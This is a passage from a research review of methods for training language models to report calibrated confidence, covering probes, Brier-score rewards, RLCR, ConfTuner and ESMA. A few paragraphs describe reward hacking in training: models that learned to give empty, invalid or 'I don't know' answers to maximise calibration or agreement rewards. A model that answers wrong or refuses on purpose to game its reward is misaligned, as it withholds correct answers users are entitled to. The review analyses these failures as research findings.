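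Training on several subjects seems to matter for this transfer. Training GPT-4.1-mini on math problems alone lowered its AUROC2 on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71. Training it on trivia alone raised its AUROC2 on math from 0.53 to 0.63, but its accuracy on math fell from 21% to 6%, so the rise in AUROC2 is hard to interpret.

The trained confidence also took much less compute than sampling. On the three training subjects, agreement among ten samples had AUROC2 values of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79. The trained model's confidence from a single response scored nearly as high on exam questions and math, and higher on trivia.

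### Choosing the surer of two answers

Training on comparisons did little to improve stated confidence. In the table, it raised AUROC2 somewhat on the training subjects, mostly on exam questions, but not on any of the new subjects.

Training on confidence values did not help with comparisons either. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini picked the question with more agreement in 67% of medical pairs and 55% of legal pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After training on confidence values, the figures were 67% and 50%. Training on comparisons raised them to 75% and 58%, and training on both tasks raised them to 78% and 71%.

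The result is less clear when measured by how often the model picked the question it had answered correctly. Training on confidence values coincided with a rise in that rate from 66% to 74% in medicine and from 70% to 74% in law, although Steyvers and colleagues report no overall change.

They conclude that the model learned the two tasks as separate routines instead of drawing on one shared signal of uncertainty. But the results also fit a single internal signal that training has to connect separately to each kind of output. A model trained on comparisons practises writing only "Q1" or "Q2". Even if its internal ranking of questions improved, it could still state the same few confidence values as before, and AUROC2 would hardly change.

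Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best results on all three new subjects. Part of this gain may come from having more training data, since the combined set included the examples for both tasks. But Llama did better at comparisons in the new subjects when it trained on comparisons alone (69% on average, against 66% with both).

### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated what a model learns from this kind of training. They used ten small open models and three kinds of multiple-choice question: MMLU-Pro, medical exams, and arithmetic such as 48,213 × 87. Each model predicted its accuracy on a question before answering it, so it had no written answer to check.

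Accuracy on a question here means the probability the original model gives to the correct option. To predict it, the researchers attached a probe to the end of the network and trained the probe together with a LoRA correction to the network. The corrected network can no longer answer questions, so it is in effect a second model that predicts the first one's accuracy.

On topics held out from training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with only 0.04 for the percentages that the original models stated. As the paper acknowledges, the two differ in how confidence was read out as well as in training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on unchanged open models did better than the models' stated confidence in all three domains it tested, so some of the rise would probably have appeared without any change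 to the network. Fitting a probe to the original network would show how much.

The baseline may also have been unusually weak, because the researchers prompted even the chat models in plain text, without their usual chat format, and looked for a percentage only in the first five tokens of the reply.

### Accuracy tracking and consistency tracking

A prediction can correlate with accuracy without really tracking it. Yax and colleagues compared accuracy with output consistency, which is how strongly the model's probability is concentrated on one option:

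consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options).

It is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all its probability on one option. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Three models might respond like this:

| Probability of Canberra | Probability of Sydney | Probability of each other city | Accuracy | Consistency |
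|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The last model will give the wrong answer, "Sydney", 97 times in 100. If its confidence tracks consistency, it will be as confident as the first model.

Consistency is still a useful guide for a competent model, which is usually right when it strongly prefers one option. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions where its consistency is 0.88, and consistency is the only information available. The prediction of its accuracy with the lowest squared error is then about 0.78 (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01) for every such question, including the one about Australia. So even a model trained to predict its accuracy will overestimate it on consistent errors, unless other information distinguishes them from consistent correct answers.

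On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence tracked consistency (correlation 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic, the same model's trained confidence tracked accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. They tested on whole categories that were left out of training. In arithmetic, the held-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is similar to the training categories of multiplication by longer numbers and addition of one-digit numbers. Ophthalmology, one of the held-out medical topics, is not as similar to anything in the training set.

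The researchers tested this explanation by trying every trained model on every dataset. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic, so arithmetic questions alone don't make confidence track accuracy. The less a test question's text resembled the closest training questions, the more confidence tended to match consistency instead of accuracy.

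Confidence also began to track consistency early in training, and that relationship then held steady. It began to track accuracy later, and in science and medicine it did so only on the training questions.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state that exists for any question. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, the kind an observer could get by watching someone work. An observer who has seen you fail at long multiplication can predict that you will fail at it again, but hasn't learned how well you know geography.

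The evidence for accuracy tracking is narrower than the evidence for consistency tracking. Accuracy tracking dominated on held-out questions only in arithmetic, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle. Consistency tracking remained after the move. This helps address the concern that the probe at the end might have picked up consistency only because that part of the network feeds directly into the option probabilities.

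### Errors that repeat

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In addition to the four unanimous errors out of nine for one model on trivia, Meyer and colleagues found two out of eight for another. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied them on a larger scale. They counted an error as consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer, and that answer was wrong. They then measured how well several readouts separated right answers from each type of error. These are the AUROC2 values for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia:

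| Readout | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Agreement is nearly useless for detecting consistent errors, as we would expect from their definition. But the probes did much better than chance, even when the training and test questions came from different datasets. At least some highly consistent errors are therefore detectable from inside the model, which is evidence against a suggestion by Yax and colleagues that they may not be.

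The two studies are not directly comparable. Tan and colleagues trained these probes on sets in which every error was consistent, and applied them after the model had answered. Yax and colleagues used ordinary mixtures of questions and made the prediction before the model answered. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes had lower calibration error when applied after the model had worked out its solution than before, so the timing could account for part of the difference.

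### From internal uncertainty to stated confidence

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that a model already has a weak internal signal of how uncertain its answer is, and that training mostly teaches the model to use that signal when it reports its confidence. The researchers tested four predictions of this idea on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers used two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model answered a multiple-choice question in one run and stated its confidence in another. They compared the stated confidence with how widely the model spread its probability over the options in the first run. In the Delegate Game, which follows the design in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, the model decided whether to answer a question or delegate it.

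As predicted, the pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance. The match improved after instruction tuning and again after fine-tuning with LoRA.

Training on one task was also expected to help with the other. Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game did improve stated confidence, even though its targets were only "answer" or "delegate". This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, who found that training on comparisons between questions did not improve stated confidence. A possible reason is that delegating is a judgement about one question, much like a two-level confidence rating, while a comparison requires the model to weigh one question against another. The studies also used different measures, since Steyvers and colleagues checked confidence against correctness.

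The third test used probes to check whether training leads the network to use its uncertainty when reporting confidence. After training, the network's activations while it stated its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty when answering, as this explanation predicts. The direction in activation space that encoded reported confidence also aligned with the one that encoded certainty about the answer.

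Finally, the researchers intervened on the activations along the relevant directions, which changed the model's reported confidence but left the accuracy of its answers largely intact. An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found similar links in a larger model that had not been specifically trained on confidence. The researchers identified directions in the model's activations associated with uncertainty while it answered factual questions, and these carried over to its stated confidence and its decisions to delegate. Pushing activations along these directions changed how often the model delegated. Removing the directions had a weaker and less consistent effect, so the model probably has other ways to reach the same decision.

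The study of Llama 3.1 8B compares the model's reported confidence with its own uncertainty, not with correctness. A model that puts 0.97 of its probability on the wrong answer, Sydney, and reports 97% confidence would score perfectly on the Explicit Confidence Task. The results therefore support the idea that reported confidence draws on what Yax and colleagues call consistency, but they can't show that the model recognises its confident errors.

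### New knowledge or a new connection?

These studies suggest that confidence training may either teach a model which kinds of questions it gets wrong or teach it to put into words a signal it already had.

The best behavioural evidence for a connection is a further experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement among its samples. They didn't convert agreement to accuracy, so the targets didn't depend on an answer key. On the three training subjects, AUROC2 was 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87, compared with 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86 when the targets used the answer key. Only calibration was worse, with errors of 0.25 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The model therefore learned to rank its answers better without any information about which ones were wrong. The gains in medicine and law also support a connection, as does the early appearance of consistency tracking in all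 ten models that Yax and colleagues trained.

That experiment doesn't settle the matter, because a model could also learn from examples which kinds of questions make its answers vary. An outside observer could learn the same thing without access to the model's internal state.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has any advantage over such an observer. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, from which Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either model, which makes the similar scores weak evidence about self-knowledge.

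Their other results are better evidence that a predictor can learn about errors from a record of past performance. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether other models' answers were right. Its AUROC2 for Gemma 3 27B's answers was 0.811 when it was trained on Gemma's record alone, and 0.865 when it was trained on the records of eight models, including Gemma's. It had no access to Gemma's activations, so useful confidence can come entirely from learned patterns in questions and answers. These patterns carried over well to other models but less well to other datasets, much like the accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found.

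Training might also replace an existing connection between a model's stated confidence and its internal state. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four ordinary chat models to answer questions and rate their confidence on a ten-level verbal scale. The models later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. For correctness, the ratings had an AUROC2 of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. These models' confidence already reflected an internal state, but mainly a readiness to stand by the answer. Training may improve stated confidence partly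 by making it depend more on the evidence for the answer.

A connection seems to better explain the gains on unfamiliar subjects, while learned knowledge of errors probably adds to the gains on questions close to the training data. The Gemma result could reflect either, because its training and test questions were the same kind of trivia. Training only on correct answers, which produced no clear gain for Llama, gave the model no record of mistakes and no confidence values to learn to state.

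If this is right, training on a few subjects will help least with consistent errors in subjects the training didn't cover. A second model can help with those, because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. When Tan and colleagues combined their probe on Llama 3.1 8B with a probe that read Qwen2.5 14B's activations as it processed Llama's answers, AUROC2 for consistent trivia errors rose from 0.79 to 0.85. With probes trained on science questions, it rose from 0.74 to 0.80.

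## Do objectives that score confidence directly work better?

Most of the fine-tuning methods in the last two sections train a model to copy confidence values that researchers estimated in advance. A more direct approach lets the model choose its own confidence value and scores that value against whether the answer was right. This requires only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, but the model must not be able to improve its score by exaggerating its confidence.

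### Honest reporting under the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average score is then

0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c² = (c − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only when c is 0.7. Stating 70% gives an average of 0.21, while stating 95% gives about 0.27 and stating 50% gives 0.25. The squaring is essential because with the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the average would be 0.7 − 0.4c, and the model would do best by stating 100%.

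If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence c, the average Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term penalises miscalibration. The second remains even when c equals p, but its average across questions is lower if the model can tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct. Of the two calibrated models compared earlier, the one that reports 70% on every question averages 0.21, and the one that reports 90% on half and 50% on the rest averages 0.17. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and sensitivity, as cross-entropy does when it scores confidence against correctness.

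### Scoring the confidence tokens

A language model doesn't compute a single number c, but assigns a probability to every number it might write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to this situation. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. The training program then reads the probabilities of the tokens from 0 to 100, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

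loss = Σ (probability of writing i) × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the average Brier score over all the percentages the model might have written.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected ConfTuner loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "70", because every other number has a larger expected penalty. Ordinary cross-entropy, if the targets are "100" after a right answer and "0" after a wrong one, is lowest when the model gives "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of zero, such a model would write "100%". That 0.7/0.3 mixture has an expected ConfTuner loss of 0.42, twice that of always writing "70%".

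Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which calls for several steps of reasoning about facts, with one answer per question. These are averages over HotpotQA and four sets of questions that were not in the training data:

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC2 before | AUROC2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
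| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both measures improved for all three models, but not in proportion. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04, while its AUROC2 rose only from 0.688 to 0.738. The model mostly learned to lower its confidence percentages there. Average accuracy dropped by about two points for Llama and by less than one for the others, so the change in accuracy probably explains little of the gain.

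The gains depended on the training subject. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school math instead, its AUROC2 rose from 0.503 to 0.704 on math, stayed at about 0.60 on trivia, and fell from 0.688 to 0.655 on HotpotQA.

Another of their tests addresses whether training gives the model new knowledge of its errors or connects its stated confidence to a signal it already has. They left Llama's network unchanged and trained only a new output layer on its final activations. Average AUROC2 reached 0.656, compared with 0.674 when they trained the model itself. The unchanged activations were therefore enough to produce more than three quarters of the improvement.

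### Adding the score to a reward for right answers

In reinforcement learning, rewarding only right answers does not train a model to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Brier score from that reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a right answer 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong answer −c², where c is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1.

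It may seem risky to combine the two, since a model could give up on a hard question to protect its Brier score. The algebra rules this out. If the model honestly reports a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting the true chance that it is right.

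Without the reward for being right, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). Both honest answers now earn −0.21, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 0, the maximum. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

For their main experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting passages, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a proper score into an incentive for overconfidence. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other sets of questions:

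| Training and readout | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC2 | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC2, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
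| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and raised the AUROC2 of stated confidence from chance to 0.69, at nearly the same accuracy. But the model trained only for correctness still had a useful signal in its token probabilities, which separated right from wrong answers on HotpotQA slightly better than RLCR's stated percentages did (third row). Training with the ordinary reward had not led the model to reflect that information in its stated percentages. On the other six datasets, RLCR's percentages were clearly better than the token probabilities.

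The two trained models also had different prompts, and only the RLCR model analyzed its uncertainty before stating a percentage. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error was still only 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the calibration gain, though the results of this test don't include AUROC2.

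Sensitivity improved less consistently than calibration. With OLMo 2 7B, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for the correctness reward, but its AUROC2 was only 0.58, compared with 0.51. With Qwen3 8B, AUROC2 was 0.58 for RLCR and 0.53 for the correctness reward. Training on math problems gave a larger difference in AUROC2, 0.67 against 0.47.

A further run improved calibration but produced little sensitivity. It started from the correctness-trained model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the percentage, so the model could no longer raise its reward by making its answers worse. Calibration error fell to 0.08, but AUROC2 was just 0.53. The model's average Brier score was 0.24, about what it would have got by stating its overall accuracy, 62%, for every question (0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24). A proper score rewards sensitivity, but training can still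 produce confidence close to a well-chosen constant.

### Asking a model whether it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses a yes-or-no judgement instead of a percentage. In one run, the model answers a trivia question. In a separate run, it is given the same question and asked only whether it knows the answer. The two runs share no context, so the model can't base its "Yes" on an answer it has already written.

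The model's "Yes" or "No" agrees with the result when it says "Yes" and its answer is right, or "No" and its answer is wrong. The rate of agreement can be high without any self-knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 90.7%, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 92.7% by always saying "Yes".

The researchers therefore use Type-2 d':

Type-2 d' = z(share of right answers with "Yes") − z(share of wrong answers with "Yes").

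A model that says "Yes" equally often to questions it answers correctly and questions it gets wrong has a Type-2 d' of 0, however often that is. Before training, Qwen2.5 1.5B said "Yes" to 58% of the questions it answered correctly and 50% of those it got wrong, for a Type-2 d' of 0.20.

Subtracting z scores in this way doesn't give meta-d', as an earlier example showed. Type-2 d' doesn't involve an ideal observer or a two-way choice, so it works for open-ended questions. But it can't show how much of the available evidence the judgement uses, and it may change with accuracy. A general tendency to say "Yes" also affects it, unless the confidence behind right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width.

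### Four versions of one model

The training method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), doesn't use gradients. In each of 750 rounds, the program makes 32 copies of the model and adds small random changes to the weights of each. Every copy answers 256 pairs of questions and is scored by its average reward. The program then moves the original weights towards the changes that earned above-average scores and away from the others. Because the method uses only this score from each copy, the reward can depend on both runs together.

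The joint reward gives one point for a right answer and one point for agreement:

| | Says "Yes" | Says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

To find out which part of the reward mattered, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with each part alone:

| Reward | Type-2 d' | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.20 | 53.3% | 42.9% |
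| Correctness only | 0.24 | 54.7% | 44.2% |
| Agreement only | 0.65 | 67.1% | 35.7% |
| Both | 0.93 | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Rewarding right answers barely changed the model's self-knowledge. With the joint reward, the model still output "Yes" for 58% of the questions it answered correctly, but the share for questions it got wrong fell from 50% to 23%.

The agreement-only reward at first led the model to answer "I don't know" to every question. The program marks that answer wrong, so if the model also says "No" when asked whether it knows, its "No" always matches the mark. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries and says "Yes", its expected reward is 0.7. If it refuses and says "No", its reward is always 1. The calibration-only reward above has the same problem. Under the joint reward, trying and saying "Yes" earns 1.4 on average, while refusing and saying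 "No" still earns 1.

The 0.65 comes from a run in which the researchers cut the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0002 to avoid the collapse, so comparing it with 0.93 means comparing different learning rates as well as different rewards. Accuracy still fell by seven points in that run. The comparison between 0.24 and 0.93 is much cleaner, because the starting model, questions and optimiser were the same and the accuracies were within about two points of each other. It is some of the best evidence in this literature that the choice of what to reward can change sensitivity.

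However, the joint reward only requires the model to judge whether its answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, saying "Yes" earns 2p on average and saying "No" earns 1. "Yes" is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 50%, whether it is 55% or 95%.

The improvement also looks smaller by AUROC2, which the researchers computed from the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". AUROC2 rose from 0.672 to 0.751. If the curves are normal and equally wide, that corresponds to a rise in separation from about 0.63 to 0.96 standard deviations, less than half of the rise in Type-2 d'. This suggests that the original model's probabilities already contained much of the information that its written answers left out.

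In one test, the researchers first taught the model facts about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its Type-2 d' on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging whether it knew them. Learning which trivia topics are hard would help little with invented events, so this result supports the idea that training connects the model's judgement of what it knows to something inside the model.

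The results for the larger models are harder to interpret. Type-2 d' rose from 0.29 to 1.02 for Qwen2.5 3B, but accuracy also rose from 35.7% to 51.2%, so the model was no longer making the same errors.

For comparison, the researchers applied an existing calibration method from Kapoor and colleagues to the same models. It reduced calibration error from 0.80 to 0.08 for the smallest model and from 0.73 to 0.02 for the 3B model, while AUROC2 rose by only 0.03 and 0.04. (The starting errors are too large to fit the accuracies and AUROC2 values reported beside them, so they probably come from a different set of answers.)

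### Matching confidence to the model's own uncertainty

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) changes the goal as well as the reward. The new goal, called faithful calibration, is for a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. As in the Explicit Confidence Task, a model that is consistently and confidently wrong can score perfectly.

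The model attaches a confidence value to each sentence it writes, and the training program compares these values with the agreement among samples. It also asks the model to predict what share of its values will be close enough to count as faithful. The quality of this prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

When a response is more faithful than its group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If 80% of the values are faithful, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicted 80% and 1.75 when it predicted 30%. The program also keeps separate rewards for accuracy and for ordinary calibration.

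These are averages over ten sets of questions, where a faithfulness score of 1 is perfect. The Brier score here compares agreement among samples, not stated confidence, with correctness:

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
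| Qwen3 8B | Original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The reported gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning is for Qwen, which scored 0.83 on faithfulness, compared with 0.51 under standard reinforcement learning. Llama's gain was 9%. Much of Qwen's gain comes from better transfer to datasets not used for training. Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen's faithfulness from 0.53 to 0.75 on the training dataset but lowered it on several others.

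It is less clear that the model's self-predictions are responsible. Even a prediction wrong by 50 points gives a multiplier of 1.75, so the method nearly doubles the weight on above-average faithfulness whether or not the model predicts well. The comparison in the table can't separate the effect of this extra weight from the effect of the feedback.

These results also don't show that stated confidence became better at identifying errors, since the main results don't include AUROC2. The Brier score is inconclusive because, relative to standard reinforcement learning, metacognitive feedback improved it for Qwen but made it worse for Llama.

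### Does the choice of formula matter?

Most of these experiments compare a model whose training scored its confidence with one whose training didn't. They show that scoring confidence helps, but not that the Brier score works better than cross-entropy would. Li and colleagues compare ConfTuner with two other training methods, but those methods use different data and targets.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy to teach a model to say "Yes" or "No" according to whether it had answered correctly. This gave a type-2 d' of 0.40, compared with 0.70 for GRPO and 0.93 for ESMA. The methods also differ in how they update the weights, in learning rate and in amount of training, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss.

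Damani and colleagues compared cross-entropy and squared error directly. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B to predict whether each of the correctness-trained model's answers was right, once with each loss. They also ran RLCR with the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy against correctness, in place of the Brier score.

The logarithmic score has a theoretical flaw in this role because its penalty has no upper limit, so a reward of 1 for a right answer can't always outweigh it. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61, or about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. On a guessing game designed to be uncertain, the model trained with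 the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34% of the time. This collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

These are the results for confidence, where the labels say whether each answer was right:

| What was trained, and test questions | AUROC2, cross-entropy | AUROC2, Brier | Calibration error, cross-entropy | Calibration error, Brier |
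|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor, HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Same predictor, six other sets | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Separate predictor, math | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same predictor, five other sets | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| RLCR, six other sets | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

AUROC2 never differs by more than 0.02 between the two formulas, and neither formula has consistently lower calibration error. The first four rows are the best-controlled comparison because the answers were identical. In the last two, each model learned from answers it wrote itself. Softmax AUROC2 in Cacioli's image classifiers was also nearly the same after training with either loss. Whether training scores confidence against correctness seems to matter far more than which proper score it uses.

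None of these experiments compares the ConfTuner loss with ordinary cross-entropy on written percentages, which is how most fine-tuning studies train confidence. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same answers, with the same labels for which are correct, and change only the loss on the confidence token. If the targets were "100" and "0", the cross-entropy copy should in theory write only those two percentages at a temperature of zero, so many of its answers would have the same stated confidence. But for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average of the two percentages, weighted by their token probabilities, would still be 70. The two copies could therefore state very different percentages while containing the same information.

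## Does model size matter less than the training objective?

The training experiments above mostly kept model size fixed, so they can't show whether the objective matters more than size. The evidence that size matters less comes from comparing finished models, and the results depend on the model family, the questions and how confidence is read from the model.

### Which answers would the model withdraw?

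Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 leading models 524 questions in six tasks. After each answer, a prompt asked the model whether to keep that answer or withdraw it. The measure is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 30 points. A model that keeps or withdraws all its answers has a delta of 0. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC2 is 0.5 plus half the delta, so a delta of 30 points corresponds to an AUROC2 of 0.65.

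Cacioli looked for an effect of size on the task designed to test metacognition, which has 90 questions. The delta fell with size in Alibaba's Qwen family, rose in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and stayed flat in Google's Gemma family. The table also gives each model's average delta over five tasks, and the AUROC2 of its stated percentages on MMLU, which comes from Cacioli's atlas of 33 models:

| Model | Delta, metacognition task | Average delta, five tasks | AUROC2, MMLU |
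|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 | 0.637 |
| Qwen 235B | 21.8 | 23.1 | 0.621 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 5.1 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 23.0 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 18.3 | – | 0.498 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 | 0.565 |

Cacioli concludes from the first column that no single relation between size and sensitivity holds for every family. The other columns support this but don't show the same three patterns. Qwen's decline disappears in the average delta, which is highest for the largest model. Gemma's average delta falls by half between 12 and 27 billion parameters, while its AUROC2 rises slightly. Only GPT-5.4 nano comes last in its family on all three measures.

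Much of this, including most of Qwen's 19-point drop, could be random error. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a 95% interval of −1 to 22 points for GPT-5.4 nano's delta over all questions in the five tasks, even though the model made 87 errors on them. The metacognition task contains only some of those errors, so its deltas are even less certain.

The Qwen models also differ in more than size. The smallest belongs to the Next series, and the largest is a Coder model, built for programming. If size raised the delta and specialised training lowered it, the delta could still fall from a smaller model to a larger one. Cacioli acknowledges that the data can't separate explanations based on training from those based on architecture. Cacioli's paper appeared in the same month as the claim that training objectives had been established as the primary determinant.

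The paper also describes the rankings by accuracy and by sensitivity as largely inverted, which would mean that more accurate models are worse at detecting their own errors. But it reports a weak positive correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and average delta. It also cites as support the four-model study's M-ratio rankings, which Cacioli has since withdrawn.

### Thirty-three models on one exam

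In the atlas, Cacioli gave each model up to 1,500 MMLU questions from six groups of subjects. Average AUROC2 was 0.750 for applied subjects such as law and medicine, 0.703 for factual recall, 0.697 for social and moral questions, 0.688 for the humanities, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 resamples of the questions, although the models were least accurate on them.

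The apparent effect of size also varies by subject. On applied questions, AUROC2 rises from 0.633 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.742 for mini and 0.818 for the full model. On formal reasoning, the scores are 0.548, 0.572 and 0.539. These figures are only suggestive because scores for one model in one subject are noisy. Still, an exam with more applied questions and fewer formal reasoning questions might have shown a clear benefit of size in this model family.

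Comparisons across families make size look unimportant. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has an AUROC2 of 0.793, well above the 480-billion-parameter Qwen model. Cacioli later withdrew the inference that training recipe dominates scale. It came from the atlas's first version, where gpt-oss-20B far outscored gpt-oss-120B, which had an AUROC2 of 0.530. However, 980 of the larger model's 1,500 confidence values were 50s that a program had filled in when it couldn't find a number in the reply. Without them, the larger model scores 0.800, and the gap between the two models disappears.

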